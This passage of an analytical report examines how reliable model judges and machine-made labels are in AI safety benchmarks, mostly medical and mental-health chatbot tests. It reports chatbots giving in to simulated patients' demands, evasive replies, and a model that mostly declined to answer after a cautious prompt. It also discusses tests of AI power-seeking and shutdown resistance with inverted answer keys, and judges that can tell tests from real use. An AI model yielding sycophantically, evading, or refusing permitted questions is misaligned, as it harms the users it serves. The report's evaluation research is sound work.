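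Individual replies provide stronger evidence. Seven of the ten replies the psychiatrists disagreed on most concerned suicide or self-harm, when two would be expected by chance. Six of those seven answered high-severity messages. With so few messages, one or two contentious ones could account for several of these replies, but the pattern is at least in the direction the strong claim predicts.

### Where clinicians agree more

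Other clinicians have agreed much more closely. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) built MedVAL-Bench, a dataset of 840 medical texts written by a model, such as summaries of radiology reports and Spanish translations of hospital notes. Twelve physicians graded the texts on a four-level scale from no risk to high risk. On the 90 texts that more than one physician graded, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.848 for the four levels and 0.754 for a division into safe and unsafe.

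In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), chatbots played emergency doctors while simulated patients pressed them for unneeded CT scans, antibiotics or opioids. Two physicians read 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly on whether the chatbot gave in, with a kappa of 0.936. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study used a detailed scoring guide and reached an alpha of 0.77.

A structured guide can't be the whole explanation, because Jafari and colleagues also had one, with a written description of every score. The questions in the other studies were narrower. A physician can compare a summary with the original report, or look for the sentence in which the doctor agrees to order the scan. The texts in MedVAL-Bench also vary widely in quality, because the researchers told the model to add errors of different severity. The physicians graded 37 percent as no risk and 26 percent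 as high risk. This spread raises alpha for the same reason a narrow range lowers the ICC.

Agreement was lowest (0.56) when a model had to shorten a patient's query to a single question of 15 words or fewer. Such a summary always leaves something out, so the physicians had to decide how much each omission mattered. That judgment is closer to what the three psychiatrists had to do.

### What an error means when experts disagree

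A model judge is plainly wrong if it labels a response a refusal when the simulated doctor prescribed antibiotics. But when it scores a response 4 for boundaries, that score may match psychiatrist A's and conflict with psychiatrist C's. A developer can call the score an error only after choosing a standard, which includes choosing the experts.

The right standard can depend on the setting. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients recount a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress it causes. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue that a chatbot undermines this treatment if it interrupts to calm the patient or adds a crisis line number. A judge built for crisis conversations might reward the same reply. In their tests, four models acknowledged patients' feelings almost perfectly, but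 three of them scored only between 0.22 and 0.33 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for therapeutic appropriateness in the most severe scenarios. These scores came from a panel of model judges. The argument applies to structured treatment, and someone who writes to a general chatbot alone at night is in a different position.

Disagreement among experts also affects any test of the strong claim, because it can make a judge look worse on dangerous cases when it isn't. Suppose the reference label is the majority vote of three clinicians. If each is right on 90 percent of mild cases, the majority is right on 97.2 percent of them. If each is right on only 75 percent of dangerous cases, the majority is right on 84.4 percent. A judge that made no mistakes would then appear wrong on about 3 percent of the mild cases and 16 percent of the dangerous ones. A higher error rate on dangerous cases is therefore evidence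 against the judge only if the clinicians agree about equally well on both kinds of case.

Jafari and colleagues recommend publishing agreement for each factor, asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and having a person review the replies on which the experts disagree. This review is useful whichever explanation of the disagreement is right. If three psychiatrists disagree about a reply on suicide, it deserves a closer look even if one of them was careless.

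### A judge that flagged four safe answers for every unsafe one

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how far a safety result can depend on the judge. Four chatbots answered medical questions, many of which lacked important information. They answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with an "evidence-sufficiency" prompt, which told them to list the evidence they had and lacked before answering, and to avoid a definite answer if they lacked too much. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment plan on insufficient evidence without admitting uncertainty or asking for the missing information.

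The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, marked 49.3 percent of the ordinary answers unsafe and 24.7 percent of the answers to the new prompt. With a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, the improvement was smaller, at 13.1 percentage points. Of the 3,534 answers that both judges scored, GPT-5.4-nano alone marked 1,147 unsafe and Claude Sonnet 5 alone marked 15.

Physicians mostly agreed with the more lenient judge. They considered 6.7 percent of 120 answers unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano labeled 44 percent unsafe. Two physicians also reviewed 46 answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had labeled unsafe, and they judged every one safe. Even so, up to about 6 percent of the 1,147 such answers, or about 70, could be unsafe.

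These sets contained too few unsafe answers to estimate how often GPT-5.4-nano missed them. Afrasyab therefore assembled another 72 answers, choosing conditions likely to produce unsafe ones, such as prompts that ordered the chatbot to commit to a diagnosis. Three physicians could judge 66 of them, and by majority vote they found six unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six, but it also flagged 27 of the 60 safe answers, a specificity of 55 percent.

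The estimate of sensitivity rests on very few cases:

| Answers counted as unsafe | Caught by the judge | Exact 95 percent interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe by majority vote | 6 of 6 | 54–100% |
| Unsafe according to at least one physician | 7 of 8 | 47–99.7% |
| As above, only where the prompt forced a commitment | 6 of 7 | 42–99.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had a specificity of 98 percent as a judge, but the physicians considered only one of the answers it scored in this set to be unsafe, so its sensitivity is unknown. It may catch nearly every unsafe answer or miss about half of them. A developer who chose it for its better agreement with physicians would not know how often it misses unsafe answers.

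GPT-5.4-nano's false alarms were also unevenly distributed. A judge with a specificity of 55 percent would mark 45 percent of answers unsafe even if all were safe. Yet GPT-5.4-nano marked only 24.7 percent of the answers to the evidence-sufficiency prompt unsafe, so it must have raised fewer false alarms on those. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the judge being less likely to mark cautiously worded answers unsafe. The gap between the two judges also depended on the chatbot. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe rate was 54 points above Claude Sonnet 5's for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 5 points above it for Grok 4.3. This differential error makes some chatbots look much less safe than others.

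A judge that is too strict can also lead a developer to make a chatbot unhelpful. On questions with enough information to answer, the evidence-sufficiency prompt cut correct diagnoses from 80.3 to 50.3 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75 to 17 percent, mostly because it declined to answer. A test that counts only overconfidence would record all of those refusals as safe. A single model judge scored these diagnoses too, so the exact figures are uncertain.

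The physicians' labels also needed checking. One physician called 5.8 percent of answers unsafe in the first set and 87.8 percent in the second, and gave nearly identical written reasons for 79 of the second set's 90 answers. Afrasyab excluded this physician's second-set ratings. The other two physicians agreed on 97.1 percent of the answers they could judge. However, 21 of the 90 were left out because they were cut off or otherwise unreadable, and a disproportionate share of these were answers that both model judges had called unsafe.

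### High recall from a judge that rarely calls anything safe

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) use a simulated client to draw a chatbot counsellor into harmful behaviour, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence. GPT-4o mini rates the result from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm), and a score of 2 or more counts as harmful. Two experts independently labelled 100 dialogues. Against their labels, the judge's recall was 91.5 and 94.0 percent, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that it reliably detects harm, but kappa was only 0.33 and 0.39.

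The published percentages for the first expert imply these counts:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: harmful | 75 | 7 | 82 |
| Expert: not harmful | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 11 | 91 |

The expert considered 90.1 percent of these dialogues harmful, so a judge that called every dialogue harmful would have had perfect recall and agreed with the expert more often than GPT-4o mini did (86.8 percent). GPT-4o mini flagged five of the nine dialogues that the expert considered harmless. The second expert's figures imply that it flagged 14 of the 23 that the second expert considered harmless. Both samples are small, but they suggest that GPT-4o mini flags more than half of harmless dialogues.

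False alarms matter more in this method than in an ordinary test, because the simulated client can try up to five times and stops once the judge flags harm. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 60 percent of harmless dialogues, independently each time. A harmless counsellor would then have a 99 percent chance of failing within five attempts. The real figure would be lower, because a judge's verdicts on similar dialogues are probably correlated. Still, researchers can conclude little from a high failure rate in such a search until they know how often the judge flags safe replies.

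Lee and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge the counsellors' replies. It agreed with GPT-4o mini on between 41 and 62 percent of them, depending on the counsellor. Two judges deciding by coin toss would agree on about half. Lee and colleagues use this comparison to argue that GPT-4o mini doesn't favour chatbots from its own company. That may be right, but the low agreement also means that a different judge would have given very different results.

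The experts labeled responses only as harmful or not harmful, so their labels can't be used to test whether the judge distinguishes a slightly dismissive remark from one that could lead to a death. The lowest score that counts as harmful, a 2, is described as "minimal concern".

### Missed errors and a missing category

Physicians rated 373 of the 840 texts in MedVAL-Bench as moderate or high risk, and the model judges had to identify them. Without special training, GPT-4o caught 83.5 percent of these texts and correctly passed 86.1 percent of the rest. Its roughly 62 misses and 65 false alarms nearly cancel out, so its estimate of the share of unsafe texts would be almost exactly right. As with VERA-MH's judge, the errors would no longer balance if unsafe texts were rare.

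A small judge, Llama 3.2 3B, caught only 8.6 percent of the unsafe texts. After Aali and colleagues trained it on synthetic examples, it caught 91.9 percent, but its specificity fell from 96 to 56 percent, meaning it wrongly flagged almost half of the safe texts. The same training made GPT-4o more lenient. Its sensitivity fell from 83.5 to 79.2 percent and its specificity rose from 86.1 to 90.6 percent, while its accuracy hardly changed (from 84.6 to 84.3 percent).

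The emergency-room study shows a more specific kind of miss. Three models labeled each conversation by majority vote. The panel did very well on the main question, whether the doctor gave in. Its published agreement figures imply that it found 41 of the 43 cases that one physician identified and 40 of the 42 that the other did, with at most one false alarm.

The panel could also label a doctor as avoiding the request, which meant deflecting it or giving no clear guidance. One physician used this label for 5 conversations and the other for 10, but the panel never used it. The panel labeled 53 conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with the physicians' 47 and 42, so it seems to have counted evasion as proper refusal. Evasion does limited harm when the request is for an unnecessary scan, but the equivalent in a conversation about suicide would be a reply that changes the subject, which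 may be the failure that matters most.

The voting rule caused the omission. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the label for 7.4 percent of conversations, a rate between the two physicians', but GPT-4o mini and Grok-4 Fast never used it, so they outvoted Gemini every time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that it doesn't affect their main result.

### How few severe cases the checks contain

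To measure how often a judge misses dangerous replies, researchers need examples of them, and good chatbots seldom produce any. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4 percent of prompts with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. At that rate, researchers would need about 2,600 such prompts to collect 36 failures, and the judge would have to catch all 36 for them to conclude that its sensitivity was above 90 percent.

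A large check covering all kinds of risk can still include very few examples of the most dangerous kind. Of the 360 replies that the three psychiatrists scored, only 12 responded to high-severity messages about suicidal thoughts, and there were just three such messages. The VERA-MH judges' sensitivity of 77 to 85 percent was calculated from 106 ratings of high potential for harm. That is more than most checks have, but several of those ratings can come from the same conversation.

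Dividing dangerous cases into categories leaves even fewer in each. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, simulated 369 therapy sessions with 15 patient personas who had an alcohol use disorder. Their scheme covers several kinds of acute crisis, including suicidal intent, threats to other people and severe psychological breakdown. In each, a chatbot should assess the danger, try to calm the situation, recommend emergency services and ask for a human to be consulted. A judge must recognise every kind of crisis and notice when any of the four steps is missing. If experts checked the judge on ten examples of one kind and it got all ten right, its true sensitivity for that kind could still be as low as 69 percent.

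MedVAL-Bench is the main exception, with 217 high-risk texts. That is enough to estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points, although the published figures combine moderate and high risk. Aali and colleagues obtained these texts by telling a model to insert errors, including ones that could lead to unsafe decisions. Physicians graded what was in the text, and the models also made unprompted errors, so the dataset isn't purely artificial. Still, an inserted error, such as "suggestive of pneumonia" in the summary of a report that ruled pneumonia out, may be easier to find than a chatbot's failure to give a warning.

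Most of these studies had to create harmful responses to test whether a judge could detect them. Aali and colleagues inserted errors, Afrasyab ordered chatbots to commit to a diagnosis, and Lee and colleagues used a manipulative client. Each method tends to produce overt failures. Judges may be more sensitive to these than to the occasional, less obvious failures of a chatbot that usually behaves well.

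### Whether severity predicts a judge's mistakes

GPT-4o mini was a judge in three of these studies, and it erred in different directions. In the simulated counselling study, it flagged more than half of the harmless dialogues. On MedVAL-Bench, before any special training, it was fairly balanced, with a sensitivity of 78 percent and a specificity of 81 percent. In the emergency-room study, it was too lenient. It counted 35 cases in which the doctor gave in, while the physicians counted 42 and 43, so it missed at least a sixth of the cases they found. The question put to the judge seems to matter more here than the model used as the judge. The counselling judge had to report any harm, however slight, while the emergency-room judge had to decide whether a doctor had agreed to something specific. The models being judged also differed, so the question may not be the only reason.

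The evidence that severity predicts errors is weaker. VERA-MH's judge agreed with clinicians most in conversations involving imminent risk, while agreement in *K-Bench* was lowest on the severity of suicide risk. In the emergency-room study, opioids carry the most immediate danger and had the lowest average kappa across the three judges, at 0.78, compared with 0.83 for CT scans and 0.91 for antibiotics. But raw agreement was the same for opioids and CT scans, at 91.7 percent. Kappa was lower for opioids, probably because the doctors gave in less often, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

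None of these comparisons directly tests whether a judge misses more harmful replies as the danger to the user rises. A direct test would need, at each level of danger, enough unsafe replies, similarly reliable expert labels, and separate figures for misses and false alarms. On present evidence, model judges overstate harm at least as often as they miss it, which counts against the second half of the strong claim, that errors make systems look safer.

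The clearest misses have more to do with the form harm takes than with how severe it is. The emergency-room panel overlooked evasive doctors, who failed by leaving things out. Outside medicine, the judges in the Chinese-language benchmark missed harm because it was hidden in acrostics. Severe harm can also be hidden, because a person with a firm plan to die may have good reason to conceal it.

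## Audits of benchmarks with machine-made labels

The errors of the judges that overlooked evasive doctors were easy to detect because physicians had read the same conversations. Many benchmarks don't allow this comparison because a program or a language model also produced the reference labels. A wrong label then counts as correct until someone audits it. Recent audits have found many wrong labels, but few report error rates for dangerous cases separately.

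### A benchmark of medical scores

The widely used benchmark MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and work out one of 55 medical scores, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. To produce the labels, GPT-3.5 matched notes to scores, GPT-4 extracted the facts each score needs, and scripts did the arithmetic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the 1,047 test labels in three phases.

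In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each label and the facts behind it five times. For 279 labels (26.6 percent), it found a clinically meaningful error in at least four of the five runs. A physician picked seven of these from his own specialty and agreed with the criticism of all seven.

In the second phase, Gemini recalculated each score without access to the original label, and gave a consistent answer in 887 cases. In 286 of these, or 27.3 percent of the whole test set, its answer either differed from the original label by more than 5 percent or was that the score could not be calculated from the notes. In the third phase, the researchers ranked the cases by the size of the disagreement and drew 50 from the ranked list. Three physicians split these cases and calculated the scores without seeing either label. The original labels matched the physicians' answers in 10 cases, and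 Gemini's matched in 37.

The physicians rejected 80 percent of the original labels they checked, but those labels were among the most suspicious in the benchmark. The two figures near 27 percent cover the whole test set, but both rest on Gemini's judgment. Ye and colleagues treat the closeness of the figures as a sign of robustness. This is only partly convincing, because the same model produced both figures and similar totals don't mean that the same labels failed twice. An earlier clinician review recommended removing 10.3 percent of the cases. The true share of wrong labels could be below 27 percent if Gemini was often wrong, or above it if Gemini repeated GPT-4's mistakes.

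Ye and colleagues found three recurring kinds of error:

- GPT-4 extracted the wrong fact. In one case it seems to have taken a haemoglobin value of 17.1 for albumin, a different blood protein, although an albumin level that high is physiologically impossible.
- A script applied the wrong rule. One counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice and gave a confused crash victim 16 points, on a scale that ends at 15, instead of 12. Higher scores mean a more alert patient, so this error hid how ill the patient was.
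- The question didn't fit the patient. One asked for a correction used when blood sugar is very high, but the patient's was dangerously low.

The physicians also found questions with more than one defensible answer. Some notes cover weeks of illness without specifying which day to score. To convert a high dose of methadone to an equivalent dose of morphine, physicians multiply by 12 under older US guidance and by 4.7 under current guidance, so two careful physicians could reach answers that differ by a factor of 2.5.

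### Rescoring and retraining with other labels

Ye and colleagues ran two Claude models on the original benchmark and on version 1.2, which the benchmark's developers revised without using the audit's labels. Haiku 4.5's score rose from 50.7 to 65.3 percent, and Sonnet 4.5's rose from 62.6 to 80.5 percent. Version 1.2 also replaced some notes and has 1,100 test cases, so corrected labels may not explain the whole rise. But if 27 percent of the original labels were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would have scored only about 73 percent on the original benchmark. The gap between the two models also widened, from 11.9 to 15.2 points, as one would expect after removing label errors unrelated to either model.

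The researchers then tested how wrong labels affect training. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases with the same settings. One copy earned rewards for matching the original labels and the other for matching Gemini's. On 887 test cases, the first copy reached 62.6 percent accuracy and the second 71.4 percent. The second copy also did better at every other setting the researchers tried.

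However, they graded both copies against Gemini's labels, and the second copy had been trained on labels of the same kind. Gemini labelled 66 of the 887 test cases "unknown". The original labels always gave an answer, so the first copy was never rewarded for abstaining. If it always gave a number, it would have lost 7.4 percentage points on these cases alone, most of the reported difference of 8.7. Learning to abstain is an improvement if the notes lacked the information, but showing that would require a test set labelled by physicians. The experiment does show that a model learns to reproduce patterns in its training labels, so errors in a benchmark can spread to systems trained on it.

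### Severity attached to the condition instead of the patient

GPT-4's mistakes in MedCalc-Bench varied from case to case. Labels can also be wrong because a single rule is too crude, and these errors can directly affect dangerous cases. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) describes an example. The benchmark gives a model a summary of what a patient told a general practitioner and tests whether the model escalates the patients who need more than routine care. The patients come from DDXPlus, a public set of synthetic patients covering 49 conditions.

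DDXPlus assigns one severity rating to each condition, and the first version of MedSafe-Dx derived its labels from these ratings. A patient with anaemia, black stools and a prescription for a blood thinner therefore had the same "benign" label as any other patient with anaemia. Black stools can mean bleeding in the stomach or gut, which a blood thinner makes more dangerous. A model that recommended routine care for this patient would have matched the label.

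The developers compared the old labels with a new reference on 150 cases. The reference was uncertain about 8, and the labels disagreed with it on 37 of the other 142 (26 percent):

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| One severity for every patient with a condition | 25 |
| DDXPlus's diagnosis program suggested a danger that the symptoms didn't support | 5 |
| Errors in turning the data into text, such as jaundice becoming a "yellow skin lesion" | 3 |
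| The summary could not reveal the condition, such as Chagas disease with no record of exposure | 2 |
| Genuine ambiguity | 2 |

The errors distorted the results in both directions. Seven models gave 325 answers that were unsafe according to the reference, and the benchmark passed or didn't score 140 of them (43 percent). It also didn't score 34 of the 110 patients who should have been escalated according to the reference. Of the 156 answers it marked as completely missing a danger, 67 were safe according to the reference. The strongest models lost most of their points on safe answers, so the labels made them look worse than they were.

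All of this comes from the developer, Cortico Health Technologies, which also sells clinical software. Two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote the reference, and the developer settled their 28 disagreements with help from Claude Opus 5.5. On the resulting leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first, Claude Fable 5.1 second and GPT-6 Astra fourth. The developer discloses this and flags the three scores, but when it published the report in October 2026, a check by clinicians was still in progress. The anaemia example is convincing without that check, but the exact counts are less certain.

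The developers have since replaced the labels with rules based on each patient's symptoms. On new cases, AI reviewers agreed with 196 of 203 labels. But the rules set aside cases whose right answer can't be determined from the summary, and these are harder: in the audit, 27.0 percent of model answers on such cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8 percent on the rest. About 24 percent of the adults in the dataset's test portion fall into the set-aside group. If those rates held for all of these adults, including the set-aside cases would raise the share of unsafe answers from 14.8 to about 17.7 percent. In the second round of checks, the reviewers also thought that 38 of 46 set-aside patients needed escalation. The new rules probably label the remaining cases more accurately but exclude many dangerous ones.

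*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tested models on questions about hospital records, with reference answers that a language-processing program first generated. Stinard, an emergency physician who also built the benchmark, audited 120 questions and found 56 percent of the reference answers defective. A later check found eight reference answers that wrongly attributed to the patient a disease recorded under family history, in seven cases a cancer. The automatic scorer also accepted the answer "not found in current records" when a disease was currently active, because it only looked for words such as "current".

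### Questions that models wrote about models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced model-written tests of AI behaviour. One of its datasets has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, which test, for example, whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. People wrote about a third of the questions and models wrote the rest. Crowd workers spot-checked the model-written ones.

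In 2024, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* compared human-written and model-written questions. On questions about power-seeking, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written ones and 88 percent of the model-written ones. Across all categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. Some items were duplicates, some had no question, and a few answer options contained hints such as "DON'T PICK THIS".

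The most serious fault was that the answer keys for seeking power and seeking wealth were completely inverted. A model that turns down power 88 percent of the time is then scored as seeking it 88 percent of the time, so this fault alone could produce a gap as large as Haiku's. A developer using such a key would prefer the more dangerous of two models. Spot checks of single questions can easily miss the pattern, but comparing the results with those from human-written questions reveals it immediately.

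GPT-4o mini graded the quality of every question from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2, so the human-written questions weren't clearly better. The researchers then used a newer model to generate new questions and narrowed the gap in responses to 2 or 3 points, but only by steering the model towards the topics that people had chosen.

Later tests have had similar faults. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) examined MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark based on text adventure games, while testing a detector of harmful AI behaviour. It found that 123 of the detector's apparent errors about power and harm came from the benchmark's annotations, the order of the options and unfilled placeholders such as "$player_dice_4$". One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose option B about three-quarters of the time, so its measured failure rate was 71 to 76 percent when the harmful option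 was B and 16 to 26 percent when it was A.

Developers now rely more on long simulated interactions than on fixed questions. Anthropic uses Petri, a tool in which one model probes another over many turns and a judge reads the transcript. This method needs no answer key, but the scenarios still have to be realistic. To measure realism, Anthropic researchers asked a judge to distinguish test transcripts from records of real coding work. They found evidence that the judge could succeed by picking the higher-stakes transcript as the test. The same problem would affect a realism check on suicide conversations, because the dangerous ones would stand out from ordinary use however well the generator wrote them.

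### Error rates in hazardous subjects

Few audits break errors down by subject, and fewer by severity. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates by subject for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by people. Among questions that failed a first check, 38.2 percent of the answers in biology and medicine were wrong, compared with 36.8 percent in mathematics. Biology and medicine therefore look about as error-prone as mathematics, where mistakes are harmless, although these rates leave out the questions that passed.

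*ATBench* (2026) comes closer to addressing severity. It consists of machine-generated records of AI agents at work, some safe and some unsafe, and five people reviewed every record. They changed few of the safe or unsafe labels. They also made 165 corrections to finer labels on the unsafe records: 67 to how the agent failed, 64 to the source of the risk and only 34 to the resulting harm. The reviewers were computer science students who had helped build the benchmark, so independent experts might have changed more.

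In the second round of checks on the new MedSafe-Dx labels, the AI reviewers also disagreed with "serious" labels (3 of 139) and "benign" ones (2 of 55) at similar rates. Two of the three disputed "serious" labels came from a rule that the developers then dropped. The similar rates are evidence against the strong claim, but only for cases clear enough to keep in the benchmark.

On this evidence, hazardous subjects don't have systematically worse labels. The inverted keys for power and wealth seeking do affect two of the most worrying behaviours in that dataset, but two categories are too few to establish a trend, and nothing about the fault seems specific to dangerous subjects. Errors are most clearly concentrated on dangerous cases in the old MedSafe-Dx labels, where the rule ignored the symptoms that made a patient's case dangerous.

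### Errors in human-made labels

Labels written by people can also be wrong. Zhai and colleagues confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as originally written, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Scores on the whole set rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points after the corrections. The research company FutureHouse had earlier found that 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Scale AI, which co-developed the benchmark, put the error rate at 18 percent after its own check.

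ScAN, a dataset for detecting suicidal behaviour in hospital notes, is closer in subject to a safety test. It covers 12,759 notes from 697 hospital stays. Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *Before the Labels* that one trained annotator labelled the notes and a physician independently reviewed 330 of them, or 2.6 percent. With only one annotator, it is impossible to know how often a second would have disagreed.

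The choice of patients may matter more. ScAN selected hospital stays by billing codes for suicide and overdose. By one estimate, such codes capture about 19 percent of suicide attempts and 3 percent of suicidal thoughts. Patients whose risk was not coded could not enter the dataset, much as a generator that writes only overt messages leaves out people who speak indirectly.

The annotator used the label "unsure" when a patient's intent was unclear, but a detection system built on the dataset merges "unsure" with "negative". If a safety test did the same, it would mark a chatbot wrong for responding to an ambiguous case with concern. Labels for current suicidal thoughts can also mislead, since 27.8 percent of the passages with that label contain references to the past.

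Garg and colleagues stress that their findings don't show that the labels are wrong, and they didn't train or test a classifier. Their case study is evidence about what the labels mean. It gives no error rate to compare with those of machine-made labels, so it can't show which kind of label is better.

### When reviewers see only suspicious items

Experts' time is scarce, so auditors often use a model to select which items experts read. This finds many errors per hour, but the resulting error rate applies only to the selected items.

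In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Some were selected because a second judge disputed them and others at random, which allows a direct comparison of the two groups. Two other audits used only random samples: *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which covers questions about UK public health guidance, and *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which covers records in obstetrics and gynaecology.

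| Items that people reviewed | Share with a problem |
|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench labels, 50 with large disagreements | 80% wrong |
| Cardiology claims disputed by a second judge | 27.3% wrong |
| Cardiology claims chosen at random | 2.2% wrong |
| UK public health questions, 800 at random | 5.5% ambiguous or invalid |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology answers, 100 at random | 1% wrong, 3% uncertain |

Differences in benchmark quality account for some of the range, but the two cardiology rates come from the same set of claims. Disputed claims were wrong twelve times as often as random ones, but they were rare. The study's overall estimate of 3.2 percent implies that the second judge disputed only about 4 percent of the accepted claims, so roughly two-thirds of the wrong claims were outside the disputed group. Although these figures depend on five errors, they illustrate how an audit of suspicious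 items can greatly overstate the error rate and still miss most of the errors.

Reviewing only suspicious items can also bias a safety score in one direction. In the earlier example of 100 replies, experts who reviewed only the 19 that the judge marked unsafe would correctly remove the judge's 4 false alarms but find none of its 5 misses. The measured failure rate would fall from 19 to 15 percent, further from the true 20 percent.

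Something similar may happen when auditors focus on questions that models get wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) audited 612 medical questions, nearly all of which had either divided the leading models or been answered incorrectly by all twelve models tested. Removing the 125 questions with doubtful answers raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, also received 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, mixed in so that it could not tell which were suspicious. *BioEVAL* (2026) similarly had people review 20 questions that all models answered correctly alongside 20 that few or none did. An audit without such questions can't find cases where the models and the answer key share a mistake.

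Developers can introduce the same bias when they build a test by keeping only the items that models fail. A model can fail because an item is hard or because its label is wrong, so this filter collects wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, found that 42 to 48 percent of the five best models' errors on one such benchmark were on images that its audit flagged as mislabelled. A safety test built from a chatbot's apparent failures could also collect wrong labels and make the chatbot look worse than it is.

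Mistakes that both models make matter most when the danger is covert. The labeller in the earlier example missed 20 of 50 dangerous messages. Suppose a second model checks its labels and catches 5 of the 20, but misses the other 15 because they never mention suicide. Experts who see only the disagreements can correct those 5 labels, which raises the labeller's sensitivity from 60 to 70 percent. The other 15 stay labelled harmless because the models agree on them. Some sampling designs avoid this differential error by also sending experts a known share of the items on which the models agree. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, the physicians calculated no scores for the 601 cases in which Gemini's answer matched the original label.

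## Synthetic tests compared with expert-written tests and real conversations

A test may still be too easy even after an audit has found and corrected every wrong label. Researchers have compared model-written tests with tests written by people to find out whether the model-written ones are easier. A harder comparison is with what happens when real people use the system.

### Valid questions that are easier to answer

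In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo recreate two reading tests written by crowd workers. DROP requires counting, comparison or arithmetic over a Wikipedia passage. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the guitar burns too. Each question comes with four versions of its passage, and a model passes the set only if it answers correctly for all four.

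When the researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions written for human workers, it produced few valid questions. They therefore broke the task into steps, had the model write eight questions per passage, and kept the first to pass a series of automatic filters. One of the researchers then judged 72.8 percent of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7 percent of the generated DROP questions valid under the original guidelines. Sixteen language researchers also compared generated and human-written items, and judged the generated questions valid slightly more often (64.5 against 58.1 percent for CondaQA, and 81.2 against 78.1 percent for DROP).

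Five models then took both versions. For the generated version, the researchers used only valid items on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer. The DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the CondaQA scores are the percentage of bundles passed:

| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
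| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |

Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written ones. On CondaQA, the three OpenAI models also did better on the generated bundles, but Llama fell from first place on the human-written bundles to last. The percentages imply that Llama passed 22 of 43 human-written bundles and 16 of 44 generated ones. With so few bundles, chance could explain much of that fall.

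The DROP gap may not come entirely from who wrote the questions. The crowd workers had to write questions that an older model could not answer, but GPT-4-Turbo had no such requirement. The human-written sample also seems unusually hard, since o3-mini scored 84.3 on a wider set of the original questions. Discarding generated questions that people disagreed on probably removed some hard ones too.

Generated items can be more valid yet easier because reviewers check items one at a time against the guidelines, and the plainest items satisfy guidelines best. Gill and colleagues think the generated items won approval partly because they were simpler, while the human writers interpreted the instructions in different ways and added flourishes that made their questions harder. The step-by-step prompts and filters that raised validity may also have lowered difficulty.

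A suicide test could go wrong in the same way, because clinicians would most readily confirm the labels on overt messages, which are also the messages a chatbot is least likely to mishandle.

### When synthetic and human tests agree

Other studies have found close agreement between the two kinds of test. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, gave models source texts from 12 existing datasets and had them write new questions. The synthetic questions ranked the tested models almost as the human ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The accuracy scores correlated less closely, at 0.74, and models did slightly better on the synthetic questions. The human questions were also partly the work of a model, which had reworded most of them and written the wrong answer options.

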